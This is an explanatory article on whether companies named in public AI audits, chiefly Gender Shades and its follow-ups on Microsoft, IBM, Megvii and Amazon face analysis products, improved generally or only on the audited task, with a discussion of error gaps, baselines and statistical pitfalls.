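# Do public external audits improve AI systems generally, or only on what was audited?

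## What would count as a real improvement after an audit?

In an external audit of an AI system, people who do not work for the company test its product. Academics, journalists, advocacy groups and government laboratories run these audits. The auditor gives the product inputs with known right answers, such as photographs of people whose age is on record, counts the mistakes, and often publishes the count and names the company. The practice became widely known in 2018 through Gender Shades, a study which found that three companies' face analysis products misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

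Companies sometimes release a new version of a system after a public audit. The new version may make fewer mistakes only on the auditor's own photographs, or it may work better for people and tasks that nobody tested. An audit covers only one slice of a product's use, such as one demographic group, one task, or one kind of input. Finding out what changed requires a follow-up audit, a later test of the same system, which can show improvement beyond the original slice only if it includes cases from outside that slice.

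### Outside testers and the company's own

The word "audit" has no settled meaning in this field. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, apply it to any independent assessment of a named target that aims at accountability. They classify auditors as internal or external by contract, so an outside firm that the company hires counts as internal. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, ask for much more, namely verification by third parties with deep access to non-public information. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, avoid the word because in other industries an audit is an official examination with agreed roles that covers procedures and paperwork as well as outputs. The broad sense, any test by people who do not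 work for the company, includes both hired and uninvited evaluators, who differ a good deal in access and in freedom to publish.

A company's own engineers know its product's components and intended uses, as Barocas and colleagues point out, and can trace a fault to its cause, while outsiders can usually only supply inputs and observe the outputs. But insiders also share the company's assumptions about who will use the product and for what, which *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives as a reason outside evaluators find different problems. Brundage and colleagues add that insiders have a conflict of interest, because safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early to meet a release date.

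Outsiders have interests too. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes external audits as producing objective reports, which seems too generous, since a researcher or campaigner has some reason to look for a striking failure. Outsiders also depend partly on the company, because developers decide who may use their models and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats this limit as a main part of the problem.

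Few audits have a documented record of what happened afterward. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found that their effects were often unclear. The most observable changes tended to follow studies that publicly called out a company and drew attention from the press, activists or regulators. Evidence about repairs therefore comes from a small and rather unusual set of cases.

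### Why auditors report error by group

A high average accuracy can hide total failure on one group. Barocas and colleagues imagine a test of 100 items, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A item right and every B item wrong has an accuracy of 90%.

According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, researchers at a large US technology company claimed more than 97% accuracy for a face recognition system on a test set that was over 77% male and over 83% white. If a test set were exactly 83% white, a system could make no errors on the white faces, fail on more than one in six of the others, and still score 97%.

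Auditors count errors separately for each group. The error gap is the worst-served group's error rate minus the best-served group's, in percentage points. If those rates are 30% and 1%, the gap is 29 points. The gap also shrinks when the best-served group gets worse results, which readers could mistake for progress if a follow-up audit reports only the gap. The audit should therefore report the worst-served group's error rate as well.

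Splitting the data can leave too few people in a subgroup to measure its error rate reliably. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) uses a medical test set of 5,000 patients. It includes 2,689 women, of whom 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those are Hispanic. One mistake more or less among these six changes the error rate by about 17 percentage points. To address this, the paper estimates all the groups together in one statistical model rather than separately. Auditors who use simple counts need far more people from small groups than a random sample would supply.

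### Five things that can happen next

Suppose an audit finds that a product misjudges gender in 30% of photographs of darker-skinned women, and the company then acts on the finding. Five outcomes are possible, and they can occur together.

1. The product does better on the same test items and nowhere else. The company may have trained on the published photographs, or adjusted the software until those came out right. A held-out test, made of items the developer has not seen and cannot train on, would show no gain. Education researchers know the equivalent in schools as score inflation.
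2. It does better on new items from the same slice: fresh photographs of darker-skinned women, same task. This is a genuine repair of the fault that the auditor reported.
3. It does better on other groups, tasks and conditions, for example on older faces, on estimating age, or in poor light.
4. It does better in actual use, where people meet the product outside any test.
5. The company withdraws the product or the feature.

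The distinction between new items and new conditions is partly a matter of judgement. Night-time phone pictures of the same women could count as either, and auditors should say how they classified them.

Actual use needs separate consideration because a test seldom reproduces all of it. Barocas and colleagues give the example of face verification at a workplace door. A laboratory test uses stored images, perhaps with better light and straighter poses than at the door, and leaves out the guard who decides whether to accept the system's result. It can also leave out earlier steps, such as face detection. A test that uses only detected faces will miss people whose faces the software fails to detect, because the software never reaches the matching stage for them. A company could also reduce wrongful refusals at the door without changing the software, by having guards check every rejection.

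It is hard to score a company's withdrawal of a product or feature. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, IBM no longer makes face recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification from faces. Users no longer suffer the errors of a withdrawn feature, which may be the best result available if the feature is harmful. But withdrawal doesn't improve the system, it leaves nothing for a follow-up audit to test, and customers may move to a competitor whose product is no better.

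### The transfer ratio

A single number can express how far a repair reached. The transfer ratio is the gain on an unaudited measure divided by the gain on the audited one:

transfer ratio = (fall in error on the unaudited measure) ÷ (fall in error on the audited slice)

The name is a convenient label and doesn't refer to an established statistic. Here are the imaginary product's error rates before and after its new version.

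| Measure | Before | After | Fall | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited slice, original photos | 30% | 5% | 25 points | |
| Fresh photos of the same group | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 |
| Another task | 30% | 28% | 2 points | 2 ÷ 25 = 0.08 |

A ratio of 0.8 means that most of the repair is real for the group, and about a fifth of the published gain is specific to the photographs used in the audit. At 0.08, performance on the other task has hardly improved. A ratio of 1 would mean an equal gain on both measures, and a negative ratio would mean that the repair came with a loss elsewhere.

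To get the "before" figure for the fresh photographs, auditors have to run the old version on them. They often cannot, because the company has replaced the old version by the time anyone thinks of collecting fresh photographs. Without that figure, auditors cannot calculate the ratio and can only compare how the new version does on each measure.

Detecting a small fall also requires a large sample. If each audit of the other task used a different set of 100 photographs, a fall from 30% to 28% could easily be due to chance. Each audit would need roughly 4,000 photographs for a two-point fall to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

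The ratio can badly mislead when it compares tasks of different difficulty. In October 2019 Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, ran three companies' products on one set of celebrity photographs. Microsoft's product was right 99.94% of the time on gender and 74.09% on age, and Amazon's 99.75% and 58.40%, so both had far more room to improve on age. If an unaudited task starts at 2% error and the new version removes every error, the error rate falls by only two points and the transfer ratio is 0.08, the same as for the task that hardly improved.

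Proportional falls help with this. The easy task lost 100% of its errors and the other lost about 7%. They don't solve the problem completely, because a hard task may have errors that no repair can remove. Raji and colleagues counted an age estimate as right if it came within eight years, and some people look more than eight years older or younger than they are. Their score for face detection was an average precision, not a share of right answers, so dividing it by a fall in error rate would be meaningless. The ratio is safest within one task, comparing fresh items with the original ones. A report that uses it across tasks should also give the starting and final error rates.

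### Why errors can fall without the audit's help

Even a large and broad gain may have little to do with the audit that came before it. There are three common reasons.

A system that improves after an audit may have been improving anyway. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2018) tested 127 face recognition algorithms from 39 developers on finding a person's other photograph in a large database. Searches failed 5% of the time in 2010, 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. The developers never had access to the test photographs, so memorised answers cannot explain the drop. NIST attributed it to the industry's move to convolutional neural networks, a machine-learning method for images. An auditor who criticised face search in 2014 and retested it in 2018 would have found a twentyfold drop in failures and might have credited the audit. Progress from 2010 to 2014 was so slow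 that projecting it forward would have badly underestimated the improvement by 2018, even without an audit.

Extreme results also tend to look milder on a second measurement, which statisticians call regression to the mean. *Regression to the mean* (2005) explains that the effect is larger when there is more measurement error and when researchers retest only the cases they picked for their first score. Audits are prone to this because the worst result gets the most attention. Suppose twenty products all have a true error rate of 20% on some group, and an auditor tests each on 100 photographs. By chance alone, the worst measured rate will be about 27 or 28%. If the auditor names that product and retests it on new photographs, the most likely result is close to 20%, an apparent improvement of about seven points even though the product hasn't changed. Chance on this scale cannot produce a fall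 of 25 points, but it could easily produce the smaller improvements that some follow-ups report.

An improvement that follows an audit may already have been under way. When Gender Shades came out, Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT News that IBM had been working on a new model for about eight to nine months and that it was not "specifically a response to her paper". Microsoft told the auditor it had "already taken steps" to improve accuracy, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the Deccan Herald. Companies have a motive to present a fix as their own idea, so these statements should be treated with some caution. Puri also said that IBM had directly addressed the questions the study raised, including its test set, so the audit may have redirected or sped up work that had begun without it.

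### What a baseline and a comparison group add

A baseline is a measurement taken before the audit is published. A comparison group consists of non-target companies, which are similar to the target companies but were not named in the audit. With a baseline for both groups, an auditor can subtract the non-target companies' change from the target companies' change. If a target company's error falls from 30% to 5% while a non-target company's falls from 30% to 20%, the target company improved by 15 points more. That difference estimates the audit's effect, assuming both companies would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Without a baseline for the non-target company, its 20% could reflect a big improvement or none.

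The subtraction corrects best for general progress. It corrects less well for regression to the mean, because the target may be the company whose first score was bad by chance. Taking several baseline readings, or a second sample before publication, protects better against that. Planned changes are the hardest to rule out. Release dates help a little, but often only the company's internal records could show whether a change was already planned. If non-target companies also repair their products in response to news of the audit, the subtraction makes the audit look less effective than it was.

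General progress also distorts the transfer ratio, because it raises both audited and unaudited scores and can make a narrow repair look broad. Suppose a target company gains 25 points on the audited slice and 12 on another task, so the ratio is 0.48. If a comparable non-target company gained 5 and 10 points over the same months, the target's extra gains are only 20 and 2, and the ratio drops to 0.1.

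Showing a real improvement requires a second test that matches the first, which is often hard to run in practice. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports an attempt to repeat earlier studies of TikTok's recommendations. One of those studies was built around a sports event held that year, which TikTok was unlikely to recommend years later. Where the original auditors had not released the videos TikTok recommended to them, nobody could tell whether the algorithm had changed or only the supply of videos.

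## Did the companies named in Gender Shades fix the fault that was reported?

Face analysis is one of the few fields where the auditors ran a comparable second test. Between May 2017 and August 2018, products from Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii came to make about 90% fewer errors on darker-skinned women in the auditors' photographs, and IBM's came to make about half as many. It is harder to say how much of this improvement the audit caused.

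### What the auditors tested in 2017

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited gender classification, in which a program labels a photographed face "male" or "female". It tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++. All three companies sold the feature to software developers for use in their own applications. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab. Timnit Gebru had joined Microsoft Research by the time the paper appeared, although MIT News reported that she was a graduate student at Stanford when the two did the work.

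The auditors built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, because the two existing sets they examined contained mostly lighter-skinned people (about 80% and 86%) and few darker-skinned women (4.4% and 7.4%). It uses the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The auditors chose these countries because their parliaments have many women and their populations lie near opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's Fitzpatrick skin type, which ranges from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and the auditors counted types IV to VI as darker. They labelled gender from names, titles and appearance.

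This gave four groups: about 271 darker-skinned women, 318 darker-skinned men, 296 lighter-skinned women and 385 lighter-skinned men. The auditors tested the three products on the photographs in April and May 2017.

| Error rate, 2017 | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
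| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Buolamwini and Gebru expected worse results on everyday pictures, because official portraits have steady light and show people facing the camera. They also checked whether poorer photographs from some African parliaments could explain the pattern by looking at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. On those portraits, Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on any other group.

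### Private notice, then public names

The auditors borrowed their release procedure from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw usually warns the manufacturer before telling the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a copy of the paper with the company names removed. An article in the New York Times made the named version public on 9 February 2018, and the auditors presented it at a conference on 24 February.

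Gender Shades deliberately named several competitors at once. If one company fixed its product, the others would look worse by comparison and have a commercial reason to fix theirs.

Quartz reported that IBM and Microsoft sent statements and that Megvii did not reply. IBM described a new service with different training data, and Microsoft said it was continuing to invest in removing bias.

### What had changed by August 2018

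*Actionable Auditing* (Buolamwini and Raji, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same photographs and added two companies that Gender Shades had not named, Amazon and the smaller face recognition firm Kairos. The last column of the table shows the number of days from the private notice to the company's new version.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Error gap, 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 | Days to update |
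|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (target) | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 points | 1.52 points | 189 |
| Face++ (target) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points | 190 |
| IBM (target) | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 points | 16.71 points | 66 |
| Amazon (non-target) | not tested | 31.37% | not tested | 31.37 points | |
| Kairos (non-target) | not tested | 22.50% | not tested | 22.50 points | |

The gaps narrowed because the products made fewer errors on the worst-served group. The error rate for lighter-skinned men, the best-served group, was already near zero and did not rise, falling by at most 0.3 points. Each target company's overall error on the benchmark also fell, by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. IBM was the first to release an update and improved the least. Its product in August 2018 still misjudged darker-skinned women nearly as often as Microsoft's had before the audit.

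Microsoft said it had expanded its training and test data, started collecting new data focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. It said it had reduced errors for people with darker skin by "up to 20 times". The auditors' figures for darker-skinned women give a reduction of about 14 times. IBM's Ruchir Puri told MIT News that its new model had half a million images "with balanced types" and a different underlying neural network.

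Balancing skin tones was not obviously the right fix. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, a 2018 study led from IBM Research, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues digitally lightened the faces of 212 darker-skinned women and ran them through IBM's service again. One method of lightening corrected the classification of only 5 women, and another corrected 9. They concluded that skin tone by itself has a minimal effect. The service had originally misclassified fewer than 40 of these women, so 9 corrections would be about a quarter of the errors. The conclusion may therefore be slightly too strong, though most of the errors remained.

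Hair did not fully explain the gap. The service was right on 92% of the long-haired women and only 75% of the short-haired ones, but the gap persisted when the researchers trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude hair. Further tests suggested that the lips, eyes and cheeks played a part, as did make-up, which made the network they examined more likely to classify a face as female. Buolamwini and Gebru had already suggested that darker skin might go along with facial features that were rare in the training data. A company that responded to the headline result by adding darker faces to its training data could therefore have fixed the fault only to the extent that those faces also had the rare features.

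### How much rests on four photographs

Microsoft's 1.52% error rate represents very few mistakes. Four errors among all 271 darker-skinned women would be 1.48%, so the auditors must have divided four by 263 or 264, which suggests that seven or eight women weren't counted.

The likely reason is that the auditors left out faces the software failed to detect. IBM's and Amazon's figures match exactly 46 and 85 mistakes out of 271, so those two products seem to have detected every darker-skinned woman's face. If the women whose faces Microsoft's software missed were counted as errors, its error rate would be about 4%, the same as Face++'s. That is still far below the 20.8% from the earlier test, which may also have left out some faces.

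The omission also matters because we cannot tell from the follow-up's error rates whether anyone fixed the fault that prompted the work. Buolamwini told the US Congress in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019) that the work began when face analysis software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask.

Microsoft's later error rate is also uncertain, because it rests on only four errors in 264 photographs. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4% to 3.8%. The interval for Microsoft's 2017 result is about 16% to 26%, so chance cannot explain the improvement. IBM's intervals, about 29% to 41% before and 13% to 22% after, do not overlap either. The ranking of Microsoft above Face++ is much less certain, particularly when undetected faces are taken into account.

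These intervals account only for chance in who was sampled. About 263 of the 271 darker-skinned women were members of three African parliaments who had posed for official portraits, so the intervals can't be used to estimate error rates on teenagers in Brazil or on security camera images.

### Did the audit cause the repairs?

Regression to the mean cannot explain these results. The auditors used the same photographs both times, so an unchanged program would have given the same answers.

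A more serious rival explanation is that the whole industry was improving, and the two non-target companies were meant to test for this. Their results in August 2018 were similar to the target companies' results in 2017. If the whole industry had improved as fast as Microsoft and Megvii, Amazon's product would be unlikely to have misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women.

Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos on these photographs in 2017, so their change since then is unknown. If Amazon's product misclassified half of the darker-skinned women that year, its error rate fell 19 points to 31%, as large a drop as Microsoft's, without Gender Shades having caused it. There is no particular reason to think this happened, but the published data don't rule it out.

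The comparison companies were also an odd pair. The auditors picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon because of reports that it was promoting face recognition to the police. Both were therefore already under the pressure whose effect the comparison was meant to isolate. According to Biometric Update, the chief executive of Kairos said that the company released a new algorithm in October 2018, inspired by the research. If the auditors had run their test two months later, they might have found a smaller difference between the companies that Gender Shades named and those it did not.

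Timing gives separate evidence for each target company, and it is weakest for IBM. IBM claimed nine months of earlier work, which Quartz also reported. That would put the start around May 2017, when the auditors finished their first test. The release date of 23 February 2018 supports the claim, because it was 66 days after the private notice and two weeks after the New York Times article. IBM could hardly have assembled half a million images and trained a new network in two weeks, and even 66 days would have been quick.

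IBM might have heard about the results before December, because *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini, 2017), a master's thesis submitted on 10 August 2017, already named the three companies. But IBM says it began about three months before the thesis was submitted.

Microsoft's case is more favourable to the audit. Microsoft released its update on 26 June 2018, more than four months after it was publicly named, and presented the update as a response to recent concerns about this fault in commercial products. But it had claimed in February that it had already taken steps, so some of the work may have been done before then. Megvii released its new version one day after Microsoft. The timing could reflect the competition the auditors had hoped for, or it could be a coincidence. Megvii published no explanation in English that would settle the question.

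The audit is the most reasonable explanation for Microsoft's improvement and a possible one for Megvii's. The evidence suggests that IBM's improvement came from a project already under way.

### Could the companies have trained on the test?

According to the follow-up paper, the auditors had not released the benchmark or shared it with any company before August 2018. If so, its photographs should have worked as a held-out test.

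Anyone with a few days to spare could have put together nearly the same set of portraits. Buolamwini and Gebru had named the six parliaments, explained how they labelled the portraits, and said that the pictures came from government websites. The paper's first page also directed readers to a website where they could download the data.

IBM fixed the reported fault. In January 2018, within weeks of the private notice, Muthukumar and colleagues collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments. They said they avoided the original benchmark because of its terms of use. The version of IBM's service available in August 2018 misclassified 17.5% of the darker-skinned women in the new portraits, very close to the auditors' figure of 16.97%. The researchers worked for IBM, which had reason to want a lower error rate.

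It is also fairly good evidence that IBM did not train its product on the copy. A modern neural network that had seen these portraits with their correct labels would probably get nearly all of them right, and IBM's still misclassified one darker-skinned woman in six. No comparable evidence is public for Microsoft or Megvii. Their error rates are low enough that either memorised answers or a thorough repair could explain them. Buolamwini and Raji recognised that the products might fit this benchmark too closely and called for tests on other balanced sets of faces, which several researchers have since run.

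### Why IBM reported 3.46%

IBM had published an error rate of 3.46% on darker-skinned women for its new service, but the auditors measured 16.97%. Most of the difference seems to come from the choice of which answers to count.

IBM's software returned a confidence score with each answer. The auditors accepted whichever answer had the higher score, even if "female" scored barely higher than "male". IBM counted only answers that scored above 99%.

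Suppose a product judges 200 photographs and gets 34 wrong, an error rate of 17%. If 120 of the answers pass the 99% threshold and 4 of these are wrong, the error rate among them is 3.3%. The product is the same in both calculations, but the second leaves out the 80 people who received no answer.

A threshold like this also tends to remove more people from some groups than others. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. Leaving out low-confidence answers would therefore have most often excluded darker-skinned women, the group the audit was about.

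The threshold may be only part of the explanation. Muthukumar and colleagues found that IBM's service gave nearly all darker-skinned women a score at one extreme or the other, so its wrong answers often had high confidence scores. A 99% threshold would remove only the errors with confidence below 99%. IBM also used its own set of images and tested in February rather than August.

IBM's method would be defensible for a customer whose application discards uncertain answers and asks a person to decide. The share of photographs discarded in each group matters as much to that customer as the error rate. The relevant figure for a developer who uses every answer is 16.97%.

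In *Note to Press* (2019), ITIF, a Washington technology policy institute, told journalists that IBM had replicated the first study and found an error rate of 3.46%, where that study had reported 16.97%. The first study in fact reported 34.7%, and the 16.97% figure comes from the follow-up, which tested the newer service.

### The dispute with Amazon

The press reported the follow-up's results in January 2019, and Amazon rejected them the next day. Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, set out the objections in a post titled *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Rekognition is Amazon's product.

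Wood's main complaint was that the auditors had tested the wrong feature of Rekognition. One feature describes a face, including its gender, and another matches a face to other pictures of the same person. Police use the matching feature. According to AWS, the two use completely different technology and training data, so the accuracy of one can't be reliably inferred from errors in the other.

Buolamwini responded in testimony to Congress that face recognition is one of several face analysis tasks, all of which need oversight, since a program that guesses gender or skin type can also do harm. This is a good reason to audit gender classification, but it doesn't show that a product that misjudges gender will also match faces badly. Amazon was right to ask for a separate test of face matching. The auditors were partly responsible for the dispute because they had described their targets as "commercial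 facial recognition products".

AWS also complained that it did not know what confidence threshold the auditors had used, and recommended 99%. But its post made that recommendation for police use of face matching. AWS wrote that people often accept lower confidence when searching a catalogue of photographs, which is the ordinary use of the descriptive feature. The auditors had applied the same rule as in 2017 and taken the answer the product rated most likely.

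Amazon had a stronger case about the version tested. It had updated Rekognition in November 2018, three months after the test and two months before publication, so the 31% figure was for a version that customers were no longer getting. The delay does not affect the comparison between companies, because the auditors tested all five products on the same day.

Wood then reported Amazon's own test of the new version. It used more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in gender classification accuracy across the groups. A gap of 30 points would easily have shown up in a sample of that size, so either Amazon had largely repaired the fault by then or its images were easier for the software to classify. Readers could not tell which, because the post gives no error rates and no separate figure for darker-skinned women.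 Wood also reported that Amazon found no false matches when it compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces, but this tested the matching feature rather than gender classification.

A group of AI researchers supported the auditors in an open letter. According to VentureBeat, they disputed the arguments of Wood and of Michael Punke, Amazon's head of public policy, and warned that people may trust automated decisions too much. Quartz's *AI experts are calling on Amazon to stop selling facial recognition* reported that the researchers called Wood and Punke's response "disappointing" and urged Amazon to examine all of its products. By then the argument had moved from the accuracy of one feature to whether Amazon should sell face recognition to the police at all.

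### Products and features that later disappeared

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the face recognition market and shut off developers' access to its service. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to US police until Congress passed a law regulating it.

Quartz attributed IBM's decision partly to the protests and partly to Gender Shades, which had found that IBM's product had the largest gap of the three. The audit probably provided a ready argument when political pressure came. By then it had been public for more than two years, during which IBM had chosen to repair the product and keep selling it.

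Microsoft kept its repaired gender classifier for longer, but then decided to retire it, along with features for age, emotional state, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, lists this decision under 2023. Microsoft thus concluded that it should not offer gender classification as a general service, however accurate, even though it had come closest to eliminating the reported error.

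The Algorithmic Justice League also no longer provides the Pilot Parliaments photographs used as the benchmark, because European data protection law now covers many of them. For the study's fifth anniversary, it announced that it would release the three products' original outputs. Researchers can use these to recheck the 2017 error rates, but they cannot test a new product on the original photographs.

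## Did the repair carry over to other tasks, faces and photo conditions?

Two groups of researchers later tested the same companies' products on faces, tasks and photo conditions that Gender Shades had not covered. Microsoft's repair carried over to new portraits taken in good conditions, Megvii's mostly did not, and Amazon's product fell in between. It is still unclear whether the companies also improved on other tasks, because the researchers had no matching measurement from before the first audit. The newest results date from about 2023, so they describe older versions of the products.

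### Five tasks and eighty celebrities

Raji and colleagues ran their test in October 2019, sixteen months after Microsoft released its repaired gender classifier. They picked 80 celebrities, 20 from each of the four groups in Gender Shades, and collected 20 photographs of each, half of them smiling. They gave these 1,600 photographs, called CelebSET, to products from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company whose gender classifier had not yet been publicly audited. Each product had to classify gender, estimate age, name the celebrity, recognise a smile and find the face in the picture.

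Each cell below gives the overall score, then the gap in points between the best-served and worst-served groups. The score for finding the face is average precision.

| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 99.94%, gap 0.25 | 99.75%, gap 0.50 | 85.97%, gap 19.10 |
| Age | 74.09%, gap 29.47 | 58.40%, gap 29.10 | 55.24%, gap 11.21 |
| Name | 98.69%, gap 3.90 | 87.25%, gap 6.71 | 95.00%, gap 10.50 |
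| Smile | 79.94%, gap 8.02 | 94.16%, gap 9.75 | 56.19%, gap 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 93.56%, gap 4.25 | 99.25%, gap 0.75 | 99.31%, gap 0.50 |

When classifying gender, Microsoft's product made one mistake in 1,600 photographs and Amazon's made four. Clarifai's made more than 200, and the gap in its error rates between demographic groups was close to the one Gender Shades had found in Microsoft's product in 2017. We would expect these results if the two audited companies had made repairs that worked on new faces.

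The celebrity photographs in CelebSET were an easy test, though. Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on seven sets of photographs in *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, and found that the models consistently had high accuracy and small gaps between men and women on CelebSET. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) found that commercial face matching services also do better on celebrities than on athletes.

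The companies could also have trained on these pictures, which came from IMDB-WIKI, a public collection that lists each person's gender and age. Microsoft's and Amazon's products are unlikely to have simply memorised the collection, because they scored poorly on age. But either company could have trained its product on the gender labels alone.

### Did the companies repair only the audited task?

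Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of half a point or less on gender but about 29 points on age. Raji and colleagues wrote that this "may imply" that audits push companies to fix disparities only on the tasks whose results auditors publish, but the contrast is weaker evidence for that than it looks.

The researchers had no baseline for age, so a 29-point gap could be what remained after a large improvement, or it could have been there all along. *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools* (Jung, An and colleagues, 2018) tested age estimates from both companies, but it predates CelebSET, so its results cannot serve as the baseline.

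All three products also did poorly on age. The lack of an audit doesn't explain why some gaps were larger than others, because nobody had publicly audited Clarifai's gender or age results, yet it had the smallest age gap. Its low overall accuracy can't fully explain this, since Amazon's product was barely more accurate on age and had a gap more than twice as large.

The groups in CelebSET also differ in age. Lighter-skinned women averaged 32 years old, darker-skinned women 37, lighter-skinned men 39 and darker-skinned men 41. Programs often judge young people's ages more accurately, so part of Microsoft's gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned women may come from their five-year age difference. Age is a weaker explanation for Amazon's gap, which was between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women, because their average ages were only two years apart. But each group has only 20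 people, so a product that consistently misjudged six women would produce a gap of about 30 points.

Amazon had been working on its age estimates. In November 2018, AWS (2018) announced improvements to age, gender and emotion recognition. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Launches Enhanced Face Analysis* (2019), from March, lists improvements to gender, emotion and attributes such as open eyes, but not age. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition improves Face Analysis* (2019), published in August, two months before the celebrity test, reports more accurate age estimates with narrower ranges. None of the announcements gives error rates, so Amazon may have improved age estimates for everyone without narrowing the gap between groups.

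### Age and smile scores in 2021

In *Two-Face*, Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues (2021) reran CelebSET in about April 2021 on products from Microsoft, Amazon and Megvii. By then, Raji and colleagues had published their results for age and smiles, so those tasks had been audited too.

Age accuracy seemed to have fallen since 2019, by 21 points to about 53% at Microsoft and by 17 points to about 41% at Amazon. Jaiswal and colleagues called the drop alarming and suggested that fixing one task might have harmed another.

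But the two studies probably scored age differently. Raji and colleagues describe an "8-year acceptance margin", which most readers would take to mean eight years either way. The 2021 paper uses nearly the same phrase but defines it as four years either way.

Halving the margin from eight years to four lowers a product's score even if the product has not changed. If Microsoft's age errors in 2019 followed a bell curve, and 74% of its estimates were within eight years, then about 43% would have been within four. Microsoft's product scored 53% in 2021. The same calculation gives 32% for Amazon's product, which scored 41%. Both products may have improved. This is a rough estimate, and the 2019 team may have handled Amazon's age ranges differently, but the published drop should not count as evidence of a decline.

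The age gaps narrowed from about 29 points to 16 at Microsoft and 19 at Amazon. That could be a partial repair after the 2019 results came out, or a side effect of the stricter scoring. Both companies' age results were worst for Black women in both years. Accuracy on smiles rose by 13 points at Microsoft and fell by almost 6 at Amazon, so publication did not lead both companies to improve.

The evidence on new tasks is limited. Large age gaps remained after these companies had nearly closed their gender gaps on the same photographs, but it is unknown whether the work on gender helped with age at all.

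### From celebrities to other faces

The 2021 audit also used photos of people who are not famous. It sampled 500 men and 500 women from each of the seven ethnic groups in *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019), a collection of ordinary pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *FairFace* avoided relying on politicians and celebrities, who may be older or more attractive than most people and are usually photographed by professionals. The auditors also used the Chicago Face Database, which contains 597 studio portraits of Americans with neutral expressions, taken in even lighting against white backgrounds.

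| Gender gap on undistorted photographs, 2021 | Microsoft | Amazon | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities (CelebSET) | 1.0 points | 1.0 points | 2.5 points |
| Ordinary pictures (FairFace) | 20.2 points | 10.0 points | 15.8 points |
| Studio portraits (Chicago) | 0.96 points | 7.69 points | 21.25 points |

The gap between the best and worst groups tends to grow with the number of groups, and FairFace has fourteen groups while CelebSET has four. Chance alone would produce a gap of about four points among fourteen groups of this size, so the FairFace gaps are mostly real.

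Most of Microsoft's 20-point gap probably arose in face detection, a step before the repaired classifier. The product found a face in only 5,717 of the 7,000 pictures, and the auditors appear to have counted the rest as errors. It gave the right gender for about 80% of all the pictures, and for about 98% of those in which it found a face.

Microsoft's product did worst on Black men, for age as well as gender, as one would expect if it often missed their faces altogether. In the celebrity test, too, it was worst at finding the faces of darker-skinned men. Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson (2021), in *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection*, tested Amazon, Microsoft and Google products on distorted photographs and found more errors for people who were older, looked masculine, had darker skin or stood in dim light. So Microsoft had largely fixed gender classification, but its software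 still had trouble finding some darker faces, the fault that first drew Buolamwini to the subject. The FairFace pictures are tight crops, though, and the software might find more of these faces in full photographs.

Megvii's Face++ is the clearest case of a repair that did not carry over. It misjudged about 22 of the 104 Black women in the Chicago portraits, or about 21%, after misjudging only 4.1% of the darker-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits in August 2018. Both sets of portraits are posed and evenly lit. The Chicago portraits are usually easy for face analysis software, and Microsoft's product misjudged only one of the same 104 women.

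Facial expression may be part of the explanation, since nobody in the Chicago portraits is smiling. In tests on AI-generated faces, *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found that InsightFace, an open classifier, correctly classified 85% of "happy" women but only 28.5% of "unhappy" ones. It is not known whether Face++ had the same weakness.

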